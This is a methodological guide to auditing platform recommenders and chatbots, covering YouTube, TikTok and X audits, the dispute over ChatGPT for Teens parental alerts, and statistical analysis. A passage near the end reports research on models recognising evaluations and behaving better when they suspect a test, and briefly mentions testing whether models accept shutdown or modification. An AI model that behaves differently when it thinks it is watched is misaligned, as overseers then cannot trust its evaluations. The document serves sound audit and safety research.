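In a second experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. Far-right videos nearly disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 moderate videos, however long the earlier history was. The homepage still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones, and it adjusted more slowly for bots with the longer history. An auditor who had checked only the sidebar would have concluded that YouTube's recommendations quickly stop reflecting earlier viewing.

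### Why the two YouTube audits can both be right

Suppose a man would choose far-right videos 80% of the time, and YouTube fills 60% of his recommendations with them. An audit like the one by Haroon and colleagues would correctly find that YouTube recommends mostly videos he agrees with, while one like Hosseinmardi and colleagues' would correctly find that the recommendations are more moderate than his own choices. The actual results fit this pattern, since Haroon's puppets trained entirely on one political category and then got more mixed recommendations.

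Which comparison matters depends on the claim. The first is enough for a parent who wants to know what YouTube will show a child who has started watching extremist videos, but a claim that YouTube made someone's viewing more extreme requires the second.

The political direction of any bias is harder to settle. Haroon and colleagues saw signs that YouTube favored right-wing videos, partly because it recommended more right-leaning videos than centrist ones even to centrist puppets. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 bots, reached the opposite conclusion. Each of its bots had its own Google account and phone number, and the researchers categorized political channels differently. Either choice could have contributed to the disagreement.

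None of these audits measured how the videos affect viewers. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments in which real people chose from slanted or balanced sets of recommendations, and their political attitudes changed little.

### TikTok during the 2024 election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) audited TikTok using 21 new accounts a week for 27 weeks before the presidential election. Each account had its own phone, with a faked location in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, for a minute each, then rested for 24 hours. A few neutral accounts in Georgia skipped this training. For the next six days, every account watched ten of TikTok's recommended videos an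 hour, for up to ten seconds each. Because the accounts treated all videos alike at this stage, they gave TikTok little new information about their politics.

Republican-trained accounts got about 11.5% more content that agreed with their training than Democratic-trained accounts did. Democratic-trained accounts got about 7.5% more content from the opposing side. Most of that difference came from videos attacking the party an account was trained to favor. Democratic accounts got anti-Democratic videos more than twice as often as Republican accounts got anti-Republican ones (14.2% against 5.8%).

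This is good evidence that the accounts received different recommendations, but it does not show that TikTok favors Republicans. The researchers matched the training channels by followers and likes, but 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok may have responded to that difference. Public metrics such as likes and views could not explain the gap, but TikTok also has data on how long people watch each video, which outsiders lack.

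Only 323 of the 567 runs produced enough data to use, because some accounts lost their internet connection and TikTok suspended others. To keep the comparison fair, Ibrahim and colleagues paired each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, and cut the longer record to the length of the shorter. They also disclosed that they had lowered the minimum number of videos from the 500 in their registered plan to 150. A chatbot auditor who loses accounts partway through can also pair the remaining accounts, cut their records to equal length, and disclose any change to the plan.

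### Repeating earlier TikTok audits

In early 2025 Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat TikTok audits that other researchers had published between 2022 and 2024. The work took about nine person-months. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and another team's link did not work. The papers left out details such as how long the accounts had watched each video. One audit had trained its accounts on a sports event that was long over.

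TikTok's feed had also changed, and about a quarter of its items were now advertisements. TikTok changed the code of its web pages several times during the audit, which broke the researchers' software. It banned five accounts during the audit and 15 more afterward. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers gave up on auditing there.

In the 2022 audit, following a creator affected recommendations the most, but in 2025 watching a video mattered more. The feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were only 10% similar in 2025, compared with 35% in the earlier study. With so much random variation, an auditor who compares one account with one control could easily mistake chance for personalization.

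The measured similarity between feeds also depended on how the team compared hashtags. When they counted the proportion of hashtags that videos had in common, feeds in most other countries looked almost nothing like American ones. Counting a single shared hashtag as a match put the similarity at about 65%, compared with 80–90% between American accounts.

After the audit, the team used European data protection law to request the accounts' records from TikTok. The lists of watched videos were nearly complete, but most accounts' records were missing the likes and follows. Records from ordinary accounts used only through the website had the same gap. TikTok's recommender may therefore never have received the likes and follows whose effect the team was trying to measure, which could explain why following seemed to matter less than before.

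The researchers had also updated the topics and corrected what they saw as mistakes in the earlier designs, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from TikTok itself. Their work is evidence that these audits are hard to repeat, and weaker evidence that TikTok's algorithm changed in a particular way. They recommend publishing code and data, and running audits continuously instead of once.

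### Accounts run by language models

Scripted accounts behave in simple, predictable ways. *PersonaAct* (2026) criticizes these accounts as unrealistic and hard to scale, and several teams now use a language model to choose what an account does.

Morosini and colleagues audited X in November 2024 using 14 personas drawn from US Census data and a Pew Research Center survey that sorts Americans into nine political types. They turned each persona into instructions for GPT-4o, which chose whom to follow at the start, then read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Every account used both X's algorithmic feed and, as a baseline, its chronological feed of posts from followed accounts.

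Toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed, and right-leaning posts were 23% more common, while the share of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly. The absolute increase in toxic posts was small, because they made up only 3.9% of the chronological feed.

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to run 68 accounts. In the main test, each account watched and liked 25 videos that took one side on climate change, vaccines, the flat-earth theory or US politics. After a day's pause, it used TikTok for about an hour a day for 15 days. It liked any video that matched its topic and opinion, and any cooking video.

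Across eight accounts per topic, TikTok recommended 5,117 videos about US politics, 735 about the flat-earth theory, 126 about vaccines and only 6 about climate change. Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds for every topic except politics. The accounts had encouraged this by liking cooking videos, so the audit does not show that TikTok, without prompting, replaces controversial topics with harmless ones. But all the accounts treated cooking videos the same way, so the likes alone do not explain why politics differed from the other topics. The popularity of the topics may be part of the reason.

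Four more accounts, trained on content from both sides of US politics, got mostly left-leaning videos, and slightly more of them over time. The 2024 election audit found a lean in the opposite direction, but this was a small test from January 2026 with a different method, so it does not show that the lean of TikTok's recommendations has changed.

GPT-4.1 also classified the videos for the final analysis. If it misclassified a satirical video, it could train the account on the wrong opinion and then misclassify similar recommendations in the analysis. In the researchers' checks, it identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the opinion at least 90% of the time. But the researchers picked the test videos by hand, and these may have been easier to classify than those in the feeds.

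Auditors should be careful about copying these teams' legal reasoning. Morosini and colleagues treat *Sandvig v. Barr* as permission to violate terms of service, and the two Slovak teams that audited TikTok, led by Mosnar and Pecher, treat Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act the same way. Neither the ruling nor the article gives that permission.

### When the model's biases cancel

GPT-4o may not behave like the person it is playing. Morosini and colleagues argue that this does little harm when they compare a persona with itself, because the same bias affects both sides. Let f(s) be the result a realistic user would get with signal s, such as a stated age, and let b be the amount that the model's odd behavior adds. The difference between two ages is then

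[f(s₁) + b] − [f(s₀) + b] = f(s₁) − f(s₀)

and b disappears. This works only if b is the same for both ages. Suppose the model likes too many angry posts. In these invented figures for the share of toxic posts in a feed, the habit is harmless in the second row but not in the third:

| | Account aged 25 | Account aged 55 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic behavior | 4% | 6% | 2 points |
| Too many likes, with the same effect at both ages | 7% | 9% | 2 points |
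| Too many likes, with a larger effect at 55 | 7% | 13% | 6 points |

In the third row, the platform responds more strongly to likes from older users. The comparison is still a fair test of how the platform treats this simulated persona, but it exaggerates the effect of age on real people.

On X, changing a persona's age, gender or location had almost no reliable effect when averaged over all personas. But 26 of the 252 effects on individual personas were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and they went in different directions. This suggests that X's response to a person's age, for example, may depend on how the person behaves. If it does, an auditor whose model behaves unrealistically may get the wrong answer even when comparing the model with itself.

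The biases are even less likely to cancel when an auditor compares different personas. The algorithmic feed increased toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning personas and had no significant effect for right-leaning ones. X may have caused all of this difference, but GPT-4o may also have played one side less realistically than the other. The auditor also needs to keep the changed trait out of the model's instructions, because a model told that its persona is now 55 may change its behavior to fit that age.

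### Building a history for a chatbot

Much of this procedure works for a chatbot that remembers its users. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot gives a teenager more support after weeks of conversations about loneliness. She could open 60 accounts with the same birth date and divide them at random into three groups. For three weeks, one group asks for homework help, another asks for the same help but also mentions feeling lonely, and the third does nothing. After a day's pause, all 60 accounts send the same test message. Comparing the homework group with the idle group shows whether any history at all makes a difference.

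Before sending the test message, she should download the accounts' data, where the company allows it, and check that the conversations are there, given the missing likes on TikTok. She could also give some accounts a shorter history, since the length of a user's history affected YouTube's homepage and sidebar differently. Each account should receive the test message only once, because the message then becomes part of its history.

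Counterfactual bots are harder to adapt to chatbots. A bot can replay a person's YouTube viewing exactly because a video is the same for every viewer, but a real user's messages may not fit a chatbot's new replies. An auditor could replay only the opening messages of many separate conversations, but would lose everything that depended on the replies.

Chatbots also provide less data per visit, because a YouTube page shows many recommendations at once and a chatbot gives one reply. The auditor therefore needs more accounts or conversations to detect a difference of the same size. The auditor also can't treat a history of 30 videos as equivalent to 30 messages, because recommenders use many small signals, while a chatbot may store one sentence, such as "I'm 13", and use it for months.

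To reuse their Google accounts, Hosseinmardi and colleagues cleared the viewing history and checked that the old topics no longer appeared in the recommendations. Someone auditing a chatbot has no equally simple way to check that deleted chats no longer influence its responses, so a new account for each run is safer.

Training an account can also do more harm on a chatbot than on a recommender. A bot that watches political videos adds a few views to them, but a persona that writes about suicide every day for three weeks may repeatedly take up the time of the company's safety reviewers. The history should be no more alarming than the audit's question requires, which is why the teenagers in the example are lonely and not suicidal.

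## Account settings, delays and detection in chatbot audits

A chatbot's responses may depend not only on a persona's history but also on the account's subscription, its linked parent, the age label the company has given it, and whether the company has switched on a new feature for it yet. In October 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI disagreed about the results of an audit, largely because they disagreed about the state of the test accounts.

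### The audit of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* is the full account of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests. The institute was already testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI announced the teen version on August 18. It sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half between July 13 and August 17 and the rest between August 25 and September 28. It used many of the same prompts in both periods. The teen version is a collection of settings, filters and interface features, not a separate app, so the testers first confirmed that OpenAI had turned it on for their accounts.

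Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. On linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds, ChatGPT offered a resource in 77% of its replies to these prompts before the launch and 74% afterward. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23% overall. It fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. After the launch, ChatGPT also more often suggested talking to a trusted adult.

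The institute received no parental alerts on more than a dozen newly linked free accounts with no history. Testers used these accounts to play four teenagers, two in a crisis involving suicide or self-harm and two with eating disorders. The conversations were all explicit and lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

All four alerts the institute received came from its longer tests. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from one linked account registered to a 13-year-old, and psychiatrists had judged that 251 of these called for a crisis resource. The parent account received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of the testing on that topic. Before the launch, 990 prompts on another account had produced two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it.

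Two alerts from 450 prompts can't be read as a success rate, because a company would not send a parent 251 alerts about one child, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many it meant to send. It is more striking that the new accounts triggered no alerts at all. The institute concluded from this that alerts depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a message is.

### OpenAI's reply

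According to Fried (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens isn't safe enough, Common Sense says*, OpenAI objected that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. A more cautious statement in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) says that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded" before the parental controls were fully active.

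Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reason for the delay. The company checks the parent's identity to avoid connecting a teenager to the wrong adult or a dangerous one. Once the accounts are linked, it aims to send alerts within an hour.

The institute learned of the delay when OpenAI reviewed a draft of its findings. OpenAI said the delay was about three hours, so the institute checked its records and found that some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer. The institute stood by its conclusion.

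OpenAI disputed two other findings. On the accounts that stayed in the adult version despite a week of hints, it told Fried that its age prediction deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. On crisis referrals, it said that its own larger-scale data showed more hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the study.

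### What the public evidence settles

A careful parent could not have known about the delay in linking. On August 1, OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* warned that changes to settings might not take effect right away, but did not mention a wait for alerts. By the end of November, the corresponding page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, gave a wait of "up to a few hours". A parent who linked the accounts one evening because something worried them could therefore have had no working alerts that night. This is a real gap in the product, but it differs from the one the institute described.

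The delay cannot explain every missing alert if the institute's records are right. But the institute did not publish how many accounts had been linked for more than three hours, or what the personas said on those accounts. Ten such accounts would be strong evidence that the alerts are unreliable, but two would be fairly weak evidence. OpenAI could presumably look up when each link became active, but its public statements don't include those times.

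Some of the eating-disorder tests may have taken place before OpenAI's alerts for eating disorders were working. OpenAI announced the alerts on August 18 but did not turn them on until September 10, and the institute gives no dates for most of the conversations on new accounts. One published screenshot, from a free linked account registered to a 16-year-old, is dated September 17. One of the personas with an eating disorder was 16, so at least one of these tests probably took place after the alerts went live.

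The evidence that alerts depend on weeks of history is weaker still. The accounts that produced alerts had longer histories than the new, free accounts, but the institute had also linked them earlier and paid for them. The alert about suicide or self-harm came from a test on August 28, three days after the second round of testing began, so that account had weeks of history only if the testers had used it earlier. CCDH also received three alerts on four accounts in its late-2026 test, after far fewer prompts.

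The two sides mostly agree about what happened with age prediction. Stating repeatedly that you are 13 does not move an adult account to the teen version within a week. The test could not show that the account would never move, because it ended after seven days and OpenAI allows itself 14. Fowler answers that seven days is a long time for a child to spend in the adult version. That is a fair criticism of the system's design even if it works as OpenAI intends.

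OpenAI's public documents gave the testers little reason to expect such a wait. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised that people who state an age between 13 and 17 go into the teen version automatically, without explaining whether a statement in a chat counts. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists signals such as conversation topics and times of use but gives no time limit. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI had promised to default to a safer experience when it was unsure of someone's age.

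Whether it kept that promise is still in dispute, because the institute saw no extra safeguards on the adult accounts, while OpenAI says there were some. An auditor could test this by discussing middle school from only one of two sets of adult accounts, then sending the same restricted request from both.

The two claims about hotlines can both be true. The institute measured how often ChatGPT named a hotline in reply to a fixed set of prompts, while OpenAI was describing what it showed to all its users under 18. Fried's article gives no figures from OpenAI, so readers cannot tell whether the company meant a total or a rate. A total could rise simply because more teenagers wrote about a crisis. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between July and September, which weakens the institute's comparison.

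### Five checks on account state

Some of this dispute was avoidable. An auditor can make similar disputes less likely with five checks:

1. Confirm that each feature is active. An announcement date is a poor guide, because companies often release features in stages. OpenAI released some of the teen features more than four weeks after announcing them, and at the end of November it was still gradually introducing notices to parents about suspended accounts. ChatGPT's settings show whether the company treats an account as under 18, which is better evidence than anything the chatbot says about the user's age. Where the settings show nothing, the auditor can ask the company in general terms how long a feature takes to start.
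2. Let the accounts age. An auditor could test some accounts an hour after linking, others after a day and others after three weeks, and report each group separately. The early results matter too, since some families will need the alerts on the first day.
3. Record the settings for every conversation, including the plan, the registered age, the time of linking, the memory setting and the location.
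4. Vary the history separately from the age of the account and the link.
5. Include a positive control, meaning a test that should trigger the safeguard if it is working at all.

Auditors need to record account settings more than once, because defaults change. On August 1, OpenAI's help page listed a setting that allows a linked teenager's conversations to be used to improve its models as off by default. By the end of November, it was on by default. The "before" period of the institute's audit was not entirely stable either. OpenAI widened its parental alerts on July 13, 2026, the day the tests began, according to a notice in its *Introducing parental controls* (2025).

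A conversation can also change the account. One tester described symptoms of psychosis, then wrote that it had been a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory. Any later test on that account would have started from a different history than the auditor's notes suggested. In another crisis conversation, ChatGPT asked the tester to choose between two replies because they were "giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT". Two accounts with identical settings may therefore run different versions on the same day.

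The Family Online Safety Institute, another nonprofit, had already found delayed enforcement when it tested OpenAI's earlier parental controls in November 2025, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

### Separating the delay from the history

The institute compared new accounts with short histories to older accounts with long ones, so it could not tell which difference mattered. Testing four groups of accounts would separate the two effects. A teenager can use ChatGPT for weeks before a parent links to the account, so a long history does not require an old link. The table shows what each explanation predicts if every account sends the same crisis messages.

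| Accounts | Only the linking delay matters | Only the history matters | Both matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New link, no history | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Week-old link, no history | Alert | No alert | No alert |
| New link, three weeks of sensitive chats | No alert | Alert | No alert |
| Week-old link, three weeks of sensitive chats | Alert | Alert | Alert |

The second row would settle most of the dispute between the institute and OpenAI. If those accounts produced alerts, the delay would probably explain why the institute's new accounts produced none. If they did not, that would cast doubt on OpenAI's explanation. A fifth group could have a week-old link and three weeks of homework questions, to test the institute's main worry, which was a longtime user who mentions a crisis for the first time.

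The auditor should give all the accounts the same plan and registered age and assign them to groups at random. Each group needs several accounts, since people at OpenAI review possible alerts and may judge similar cases differently. The auditor should run the first two groups before building any sensitive histories, because if week-old links alone produce alerts, the other groups may not be worth the reviewers' time.

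### What a positive control adds

A missing parental alert is ambiguous. The system may have failed to recognize a crisis, or it may have been unable to send that parent anything.

A chatbot has no built-in way to trigger a test alert, and OpenAI does not publish the exact conditions for a real one. The best substitute is a conversation that has already produced an alert on another account. After the main test, the auditor sends the messages from that conversation on the account that produced no alert. If an alert arrives, the account was able to produce one, at least by then, and the earlier lack of an alert is more likely to reflect how the system classified the main test's messages. If no alert arrives, the auditor knows that alerts did not work on that account, but not why.

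The institute's four alerts show that the system worked on some accounts, but not that it was active on the new ones, which OpenAI disputes. The institute also reports that AI mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of similar disclosures. This helps answer the objection that the messages were too mild, but it does not show whether the system was active on the new ChatGPT accounts.

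Auditors can check part of the system without simulating a crisis. OpenAI notifies the parent when a teenager unlinks an account, so an auditor can unlink each account at the end of the audit and see whether the notice arrives, without taking up the safety reviewers' time. A missing notice would suggest a problem with the link or the parent's contact details. If the notice arrives, OpenAI can reach the parent, though it may send safety alerts a different way.

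An auditor also needs a few linked accounts that discuss only ordinary subjects. If those accounts also trigger crisis alerts to parents, an alert from a test account is much weaker evidence that the system detected signs of a crisis.

### When the company notices

Companies look for automated use, false identities and banned users who come back. They don't always act on what they find. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that OpenAI had not restricted the Center's test accounts despite repeated violations of the rules. Other auditors have lost accounts or had their automated browsers blocked.

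Bot checks mostly limit the size of an audit. An auditor who meets one should slow down, type by hand or ask for permission, and disclose the change. Trying to defeat the check would add legal risk and could make the accounts behave even less like ordinary users.

Identity checks limit what an auditor can test with an invented person. ChatGPT never asked the institute's testers to prove their ages. When OpenAI does check, it uses a company called Persona, which may ask for a live selfie or a government ID. An invented person has neither, so the test of that account ends there. The auditor should record the request as a result, because the safeguard may be working if an adult product asks a suspected 13-year-old for proof of age.

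The check on parents is harder to observe because OpenAI has not explained what it examines. A new parent account might take longer to approve than one a real parent has used for years, in which case an audit would overstate the delay for most families. A team member could instead act as the parent under their own name, using their existing account, which would also reduce the deception.

If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may suspend it over a serious concern about violence and tell the parent. In an audit of violent conversations, the auditor should therefore count a suspension as an outcome rather than a technical fault. The data lost to bans are also unlikely to be missing at random. If the company closes the accounts with the most alarming messages first, the remaining accounts will no longer represent the original group. The auditor should report how many accounts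 were lost, from which groups and at what point in the script.

The hardest case is a company that recognizes a tester but does not visibly react. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the institute formally asks companies for information before it starts testing. OpenAI may therefore have known that an audit was coming, though not which accounts to watch. No public evidence suggests that it gave the test accounts special treatment.

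The institute used one 13-year-old's account for 450 prompts on many different conditions, and its mental health tests ranged from ADHD to mania and psychosis. A reviewer who saw much of that history could reasonably have suspected a test or a prank. That suspicion might explain why the parent received only one alert on each topic, although a rule against repeating alerts would explain it equally well. Giving each account one consistent story would make the result easier to interpret.

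### When the model notices

A model can also recognize a test from the conversation alone. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 at telling evaluations from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92.

Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes said that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model behaved worse in some tests, which suggests that its good behavior had depended partly on recognizing the test.

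Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to make tests of coding agents harder to recognize. These agents write and run software for a user. An automated auditor usually invents the whole situation, which can look contrived. Lim and Neo instead cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue each one as the user. They combined three situations with three agents, which made 900 tests. In one situation, the agent needed to edit a locked file.

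A separate model then compared a sample of 90 tests with other real sessions and picked the more realistic of each pair. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time, the original sessions they came from 43% of the time, and situations the auditor had invented from scratch only 29% of the time. In five of the 900 tests, the agent voiced some suspicion that the situation was artificial, but never stated outright that it was a test. One agent wondered whether the locked file was a "test/sandbox mechanism".

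This is good evidence that a real opening makes a test more realistic, but weaker evidence that the agents were fooled, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The low score for invented situations also reflects the judging model's assessment, so it doesn't show what the tested agents noticed.

Chatbot auditors can't easily copy the method. An ordinary user of a consumer app can't load a stranger's past conversation, including the chatbot's replies, into a new account, and real teenagers' conversations about suicide are too private to reuse. But auditors can borrow the realism check. They can mix their transcripts with ordinary conversations donated by adult volunteers, then ask readers who don't know the source to pick out the tests. They can also search the replies for remarks about being tested. A few such remarks are weak evidence that the chatbot detected the audit,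 since Lim and Neo's scan also flagged one of the 100 real sessions.

Detection can bias different results in different directions. A model that detects a test will often answer more carefully, so real teenagers may get worse answers than the auditor did. It may also answer less carefully if it treats the danger as fictional. A human reviewer who suspects a test has good reason not to send an alert, so a real family may be more likely to receive one than the auditor was. An auditor who finds no harmful answers should therefore worry most that the model detected the test, while one who receives no alerts should worry more that the company's reviewers did.

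## Repetition, scoring and statistical analysis

One authentic transcript is enough to prove that a chatbot can write a suicide plan for an account registered to a 13-year-old, but it does not show how often this happens. A chatbot's replies are partly random, so the same message can get a refusal in one conversation and a dangerous answer in the next. If a message has a 5% chance of producing a dangerous answer, an auditor who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one.

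A single well-documented case supports an existence claim, such as "the chatbot can do this." It also refutes any promise that the product never behaves this way, and it may be serious enough to publish. A rate claim, such as "the chatbot does this 5% of the time," requires many attempts and a count of all of them, including those in which nothing went wrong. The auditor also has to state the unit used to calculate the rate. For harmful advice, the natural unit is a reply or a conversation, but for parental alerts it is usually the account.

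Results vary because some prompts are riskier than others and because the chatbot may answer the same prompt differently each time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of variation. If an auditor sends n prompts K times each, the variance of the average score is

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

where Var(x) is the variation between prompts and E(σ²) is the average variation between replies to the same prompt. Repeating a prompt reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, where the prompts' success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, sending each prompt twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of prompts cuts it in half. An auditor who wants to generalize about a topic should therefore repeat each prompt a few times and put the remaining effort into writing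 new ones. Twenty repeats of one prompt make sense only if the claim is about that prompt.

### Comparing matched accounts

Suppose an auditor writes 200 messages about stress and sends each one from a new pair of accounts, one registered to a teenager and the other to an adult. She notes whether the chatbot refers the user to a doctor or counselor. These results are invented:

| | Adult gets a referral | Adult gets none |
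|---|---|---|
| Teenager gets a referral | 130 pairs | 34 pairs |
| Teenager gets none | 14 pairs | 22 pairs |

The chatbot referred 164 of the teenagers (82%) and 144 of the adults (72%). In 152 pairs it treated both accounts the same way, so those pairs give no sign of which group it refers more often. McNemar's test uses only the other 48. If age made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favor either account, and they would split roughly 24 to 24. With b pairs in which only the teenager got a referral and c pairs in which only the adult did, the test statistic is

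(b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 14)² / 48 = 400/48 = 8.33

The p-value is about 0.004, meaning a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in a thousand if age made no difference.

The test has several versions, which can give different results in small samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five of them in 9,595 scenarios. The "exact" version, traditionally advised for small samples, proved far too cautious. In a medical study of 21 children it gave a p-value of 0.070, while a variant called mid-p gave 0.039. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p, or the plain formula above if a false-positive rate that sometimes slightly exceeds 5% is acceptable. Both give a p-value of about 0.004 for the invented figures.

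A p-value does not show how large the difference is. For that, the auditor needs a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of studies. The standard error of the difference is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √46 / 200 = 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of about 3.4 to 16.6 points around the observed difference of 10. The data therefore fit anything from a small gap to a large one. If the auditor had ignored the pairing and treated the accounts as two separate groups, the interval would have been wider, at about 1.8 to 18.2 points. Pairing helps because a message that draws a referral for one account tends to draw one for the other.

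### Many prompts on a few accounts

The calculation above assumes that the pairs are independent, which is why each message came from a new pair of accounts. Most auditors, however, reuse accounts. Suppose an auditor sends 200 prompts from each of 20 accounts, or 4,000 in all (these figures are also invented). The replies on one account may resemble each other because they share a memory, an age label or an experimental version of the product. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if replies on the same account are no more alike than replies on different accounts, and 1 if every reply on an account gets the same score.

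With m prompts per account, the design effect shows how much the resemblance inflates the variance:

1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95

Even a correlation as small as 0.05 reduces the 4,000 replies to about 365 effective observations (4,000 divided by the design effect of 10.95). If 10% of the replies were harmful, the correct 95% interval would be 10% plus or minus 3.1 points, compared with 0.9 points if the correlation were ignored.

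Sending more prompts from the same accounts hardly helps. With 8,000 prompts, the auditor would have about 382 effective observations, and she would have fewer than 400 however many prompts she sent. Spreading the original 4,000 prompts over 200 accounts would give her about 2,050.

Auditors rarely know ρ in advance, but they can estimate it from a pilot or calculate "clustered" standard errors directly from the results. Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.1 to 3 times as large as naive ones on three standard tests of language models. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that does these calculations. Clustered standard errors can still be too small when there are only about 20 accounts, which is another reason to open more.

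Prompts can form clusters too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used six paraphrases of each question but treated each question as a single independent unit. Similarly, an auditor who rewords one request about diets six times does not have six independent prompts.

### When no alert arrives

In another invented audit, 12 independent accounts send crisis messages and none of the linked parents gets an alert. The observed alert rate is zero, but the true rate need not be. If each account has a probability p of producing an alert, the chance that all 12 produce none is (1 − p)¹². The highest value of p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

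p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22

The true alert rate could therefore be as high as 22%, based on a one-sided 95% bound. Dividing 3 by the number of accounts approximates this bound. It gives 25% here and is more accurate for larger samples. The auditor would need 59 accounts without an alert to bring the bound below 5%.

Twelve missing alerts are still strong evidence against a system that is supposed to work most of the time. If alerts reached half of parents, 12 misses in a row would happen about once in 4,000 audits. But this holds only if the accounts are independent. A single shared fault, such as a parental link that isn't active yet, could explain all 12 misses, and the 12 accounts would then provide little more evidence than one. That is why the times when the accounts were linked matter so much in the dispute over Common Sense Media's missing alerts.

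The same bound applies to reassuring results. If an auditor finds no harmful answer in 12 independent conversations, the chatbot could still give one in up to 22% of such conversations. Larger audits give tighter bounds. Figueira and colleagues ran 144 experiments per chatbot and found that no chatbot blocked a child persona. If those runs were independent, each chatbot would block at most about 2% of such users. The true bound is probably looser because the runs included repeats of the same scripts.

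### Rubrics and human coders

Before calculating any of these figures, someone has to decide which replies count as referrals or as harmful. A rubric breaks that decision into questions that different people would answer in the same way. For example, answering "Does the reply give a daily calorie target below 1,200?" depends much less on the coder's judgment than answering "Is this diet advice harmful?"

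The rubric also has to specify in advance how to score borderline cases, because they can change the rate. When Kaplan tested whether models accept being stopped or modified, he counted conditional acceptance as a failure. That is defensible, but readers who disagree need to know how many replies were conditional acceptances.

Too many overlapping categories make coding unreliable. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, two research assistants scored each reply for eight behaviors, such as sycophancy, escalation and pushback, and rated each behavior's strength from 1 to 3. The correlation between their scores was only 0.41. The researchers thought that more training and fewer overlapping behaviors would have improved it. The main results did not depend on which grader they used, but in an audit with a smaller effect, so much disagreement might have changed the conclusion.

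Coders should not know which account or product a reply came from, since they may judge a reply more harshly if they expect it to be bad. The assistants in that study pasted messages into ChatGPT by hand and graded the replies as they went, so they knew which version they were grading. An auditor can instead collect all the replies before grading begins, remove their labels and shuffle them. Some replies will still reveal the account, for example by mentioning the user's age. A colleague who isn't coding can blank out those phrases, unless coders need them to apply the rubric.

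At least two people should code the same replies independently, then resolve their differences. The auditor should report how often they agreed before that discussion. The raw percentage can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose each of two coders marks 6 of 100 replies as harmful, but they choose the same reply only twice. They agree on 92 replies, mostly because both passed nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

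κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each marked 6% of replies at random would agree 88.7% of the time, so an observed agreement of 92% gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Figueira and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.93, helped by simple questions such as whether the chatbot had blocked the user.

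### Correcting an automated judge

Language models can score thousands of replies cheaply, but the share they flag is often wrong. Consider an automated judge that flags 10% of 1,000 replies as harmful. (The figures are again invented.) Its sensitivity is 94%, meaning that it flags 94% of the replies that really are harmful. Its specificity is also 94%, meaning that it passes 94% of the harmless ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that dates from 1978:

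true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.10 + 0.94 − 1) / (0.94 + 0.94 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.88 = 4.5%

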